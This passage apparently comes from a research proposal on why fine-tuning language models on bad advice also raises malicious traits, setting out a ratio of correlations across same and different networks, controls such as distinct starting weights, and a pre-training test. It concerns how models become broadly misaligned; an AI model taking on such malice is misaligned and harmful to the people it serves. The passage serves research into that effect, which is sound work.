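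for two fine-tunes of the same network and of different networks. Dividing the second by the first gives $C/(C+N)$, the common share of the repeatable pattern. If $r_{\text{same}}$ were 0.8 and $r_{\text{different}}$ were 0.2, three quarters of the pattern would be peculiar to each network, as accidental overlap predicts. A ratio near 1 would count strongly against accidents. Studies that compare only fine-tunes of one model, like those by Soligo and colleagues and by Haseeb and Tahir, can't separate $C$ from $N$. If crowding causes the peculiar part, $N$ should also shrink in wider networks.

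The researchers would also have to subtract the changes that good advice on the same subject produces. They could run the number experiment in the same networks to see what a mostly accidental link looks like. They should check that the starting weights differ, because Tang and colleagues had to train their own models after finding that some published Pythia models had the same starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones.

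Pre-training this many networks takes a lot of compute, and they must be large enough to give coherent answers. A first version using the artificial language of Askin and colleagues would need little compute.

Even if the ratio were 1, the overlap could still reflect how often the traits appear together in the pre-training text. To test this, the researchers could pre-train another set of networks on text in which bad advice and malice rarely appear together, then check whether the two still rise together after fine-tuning.
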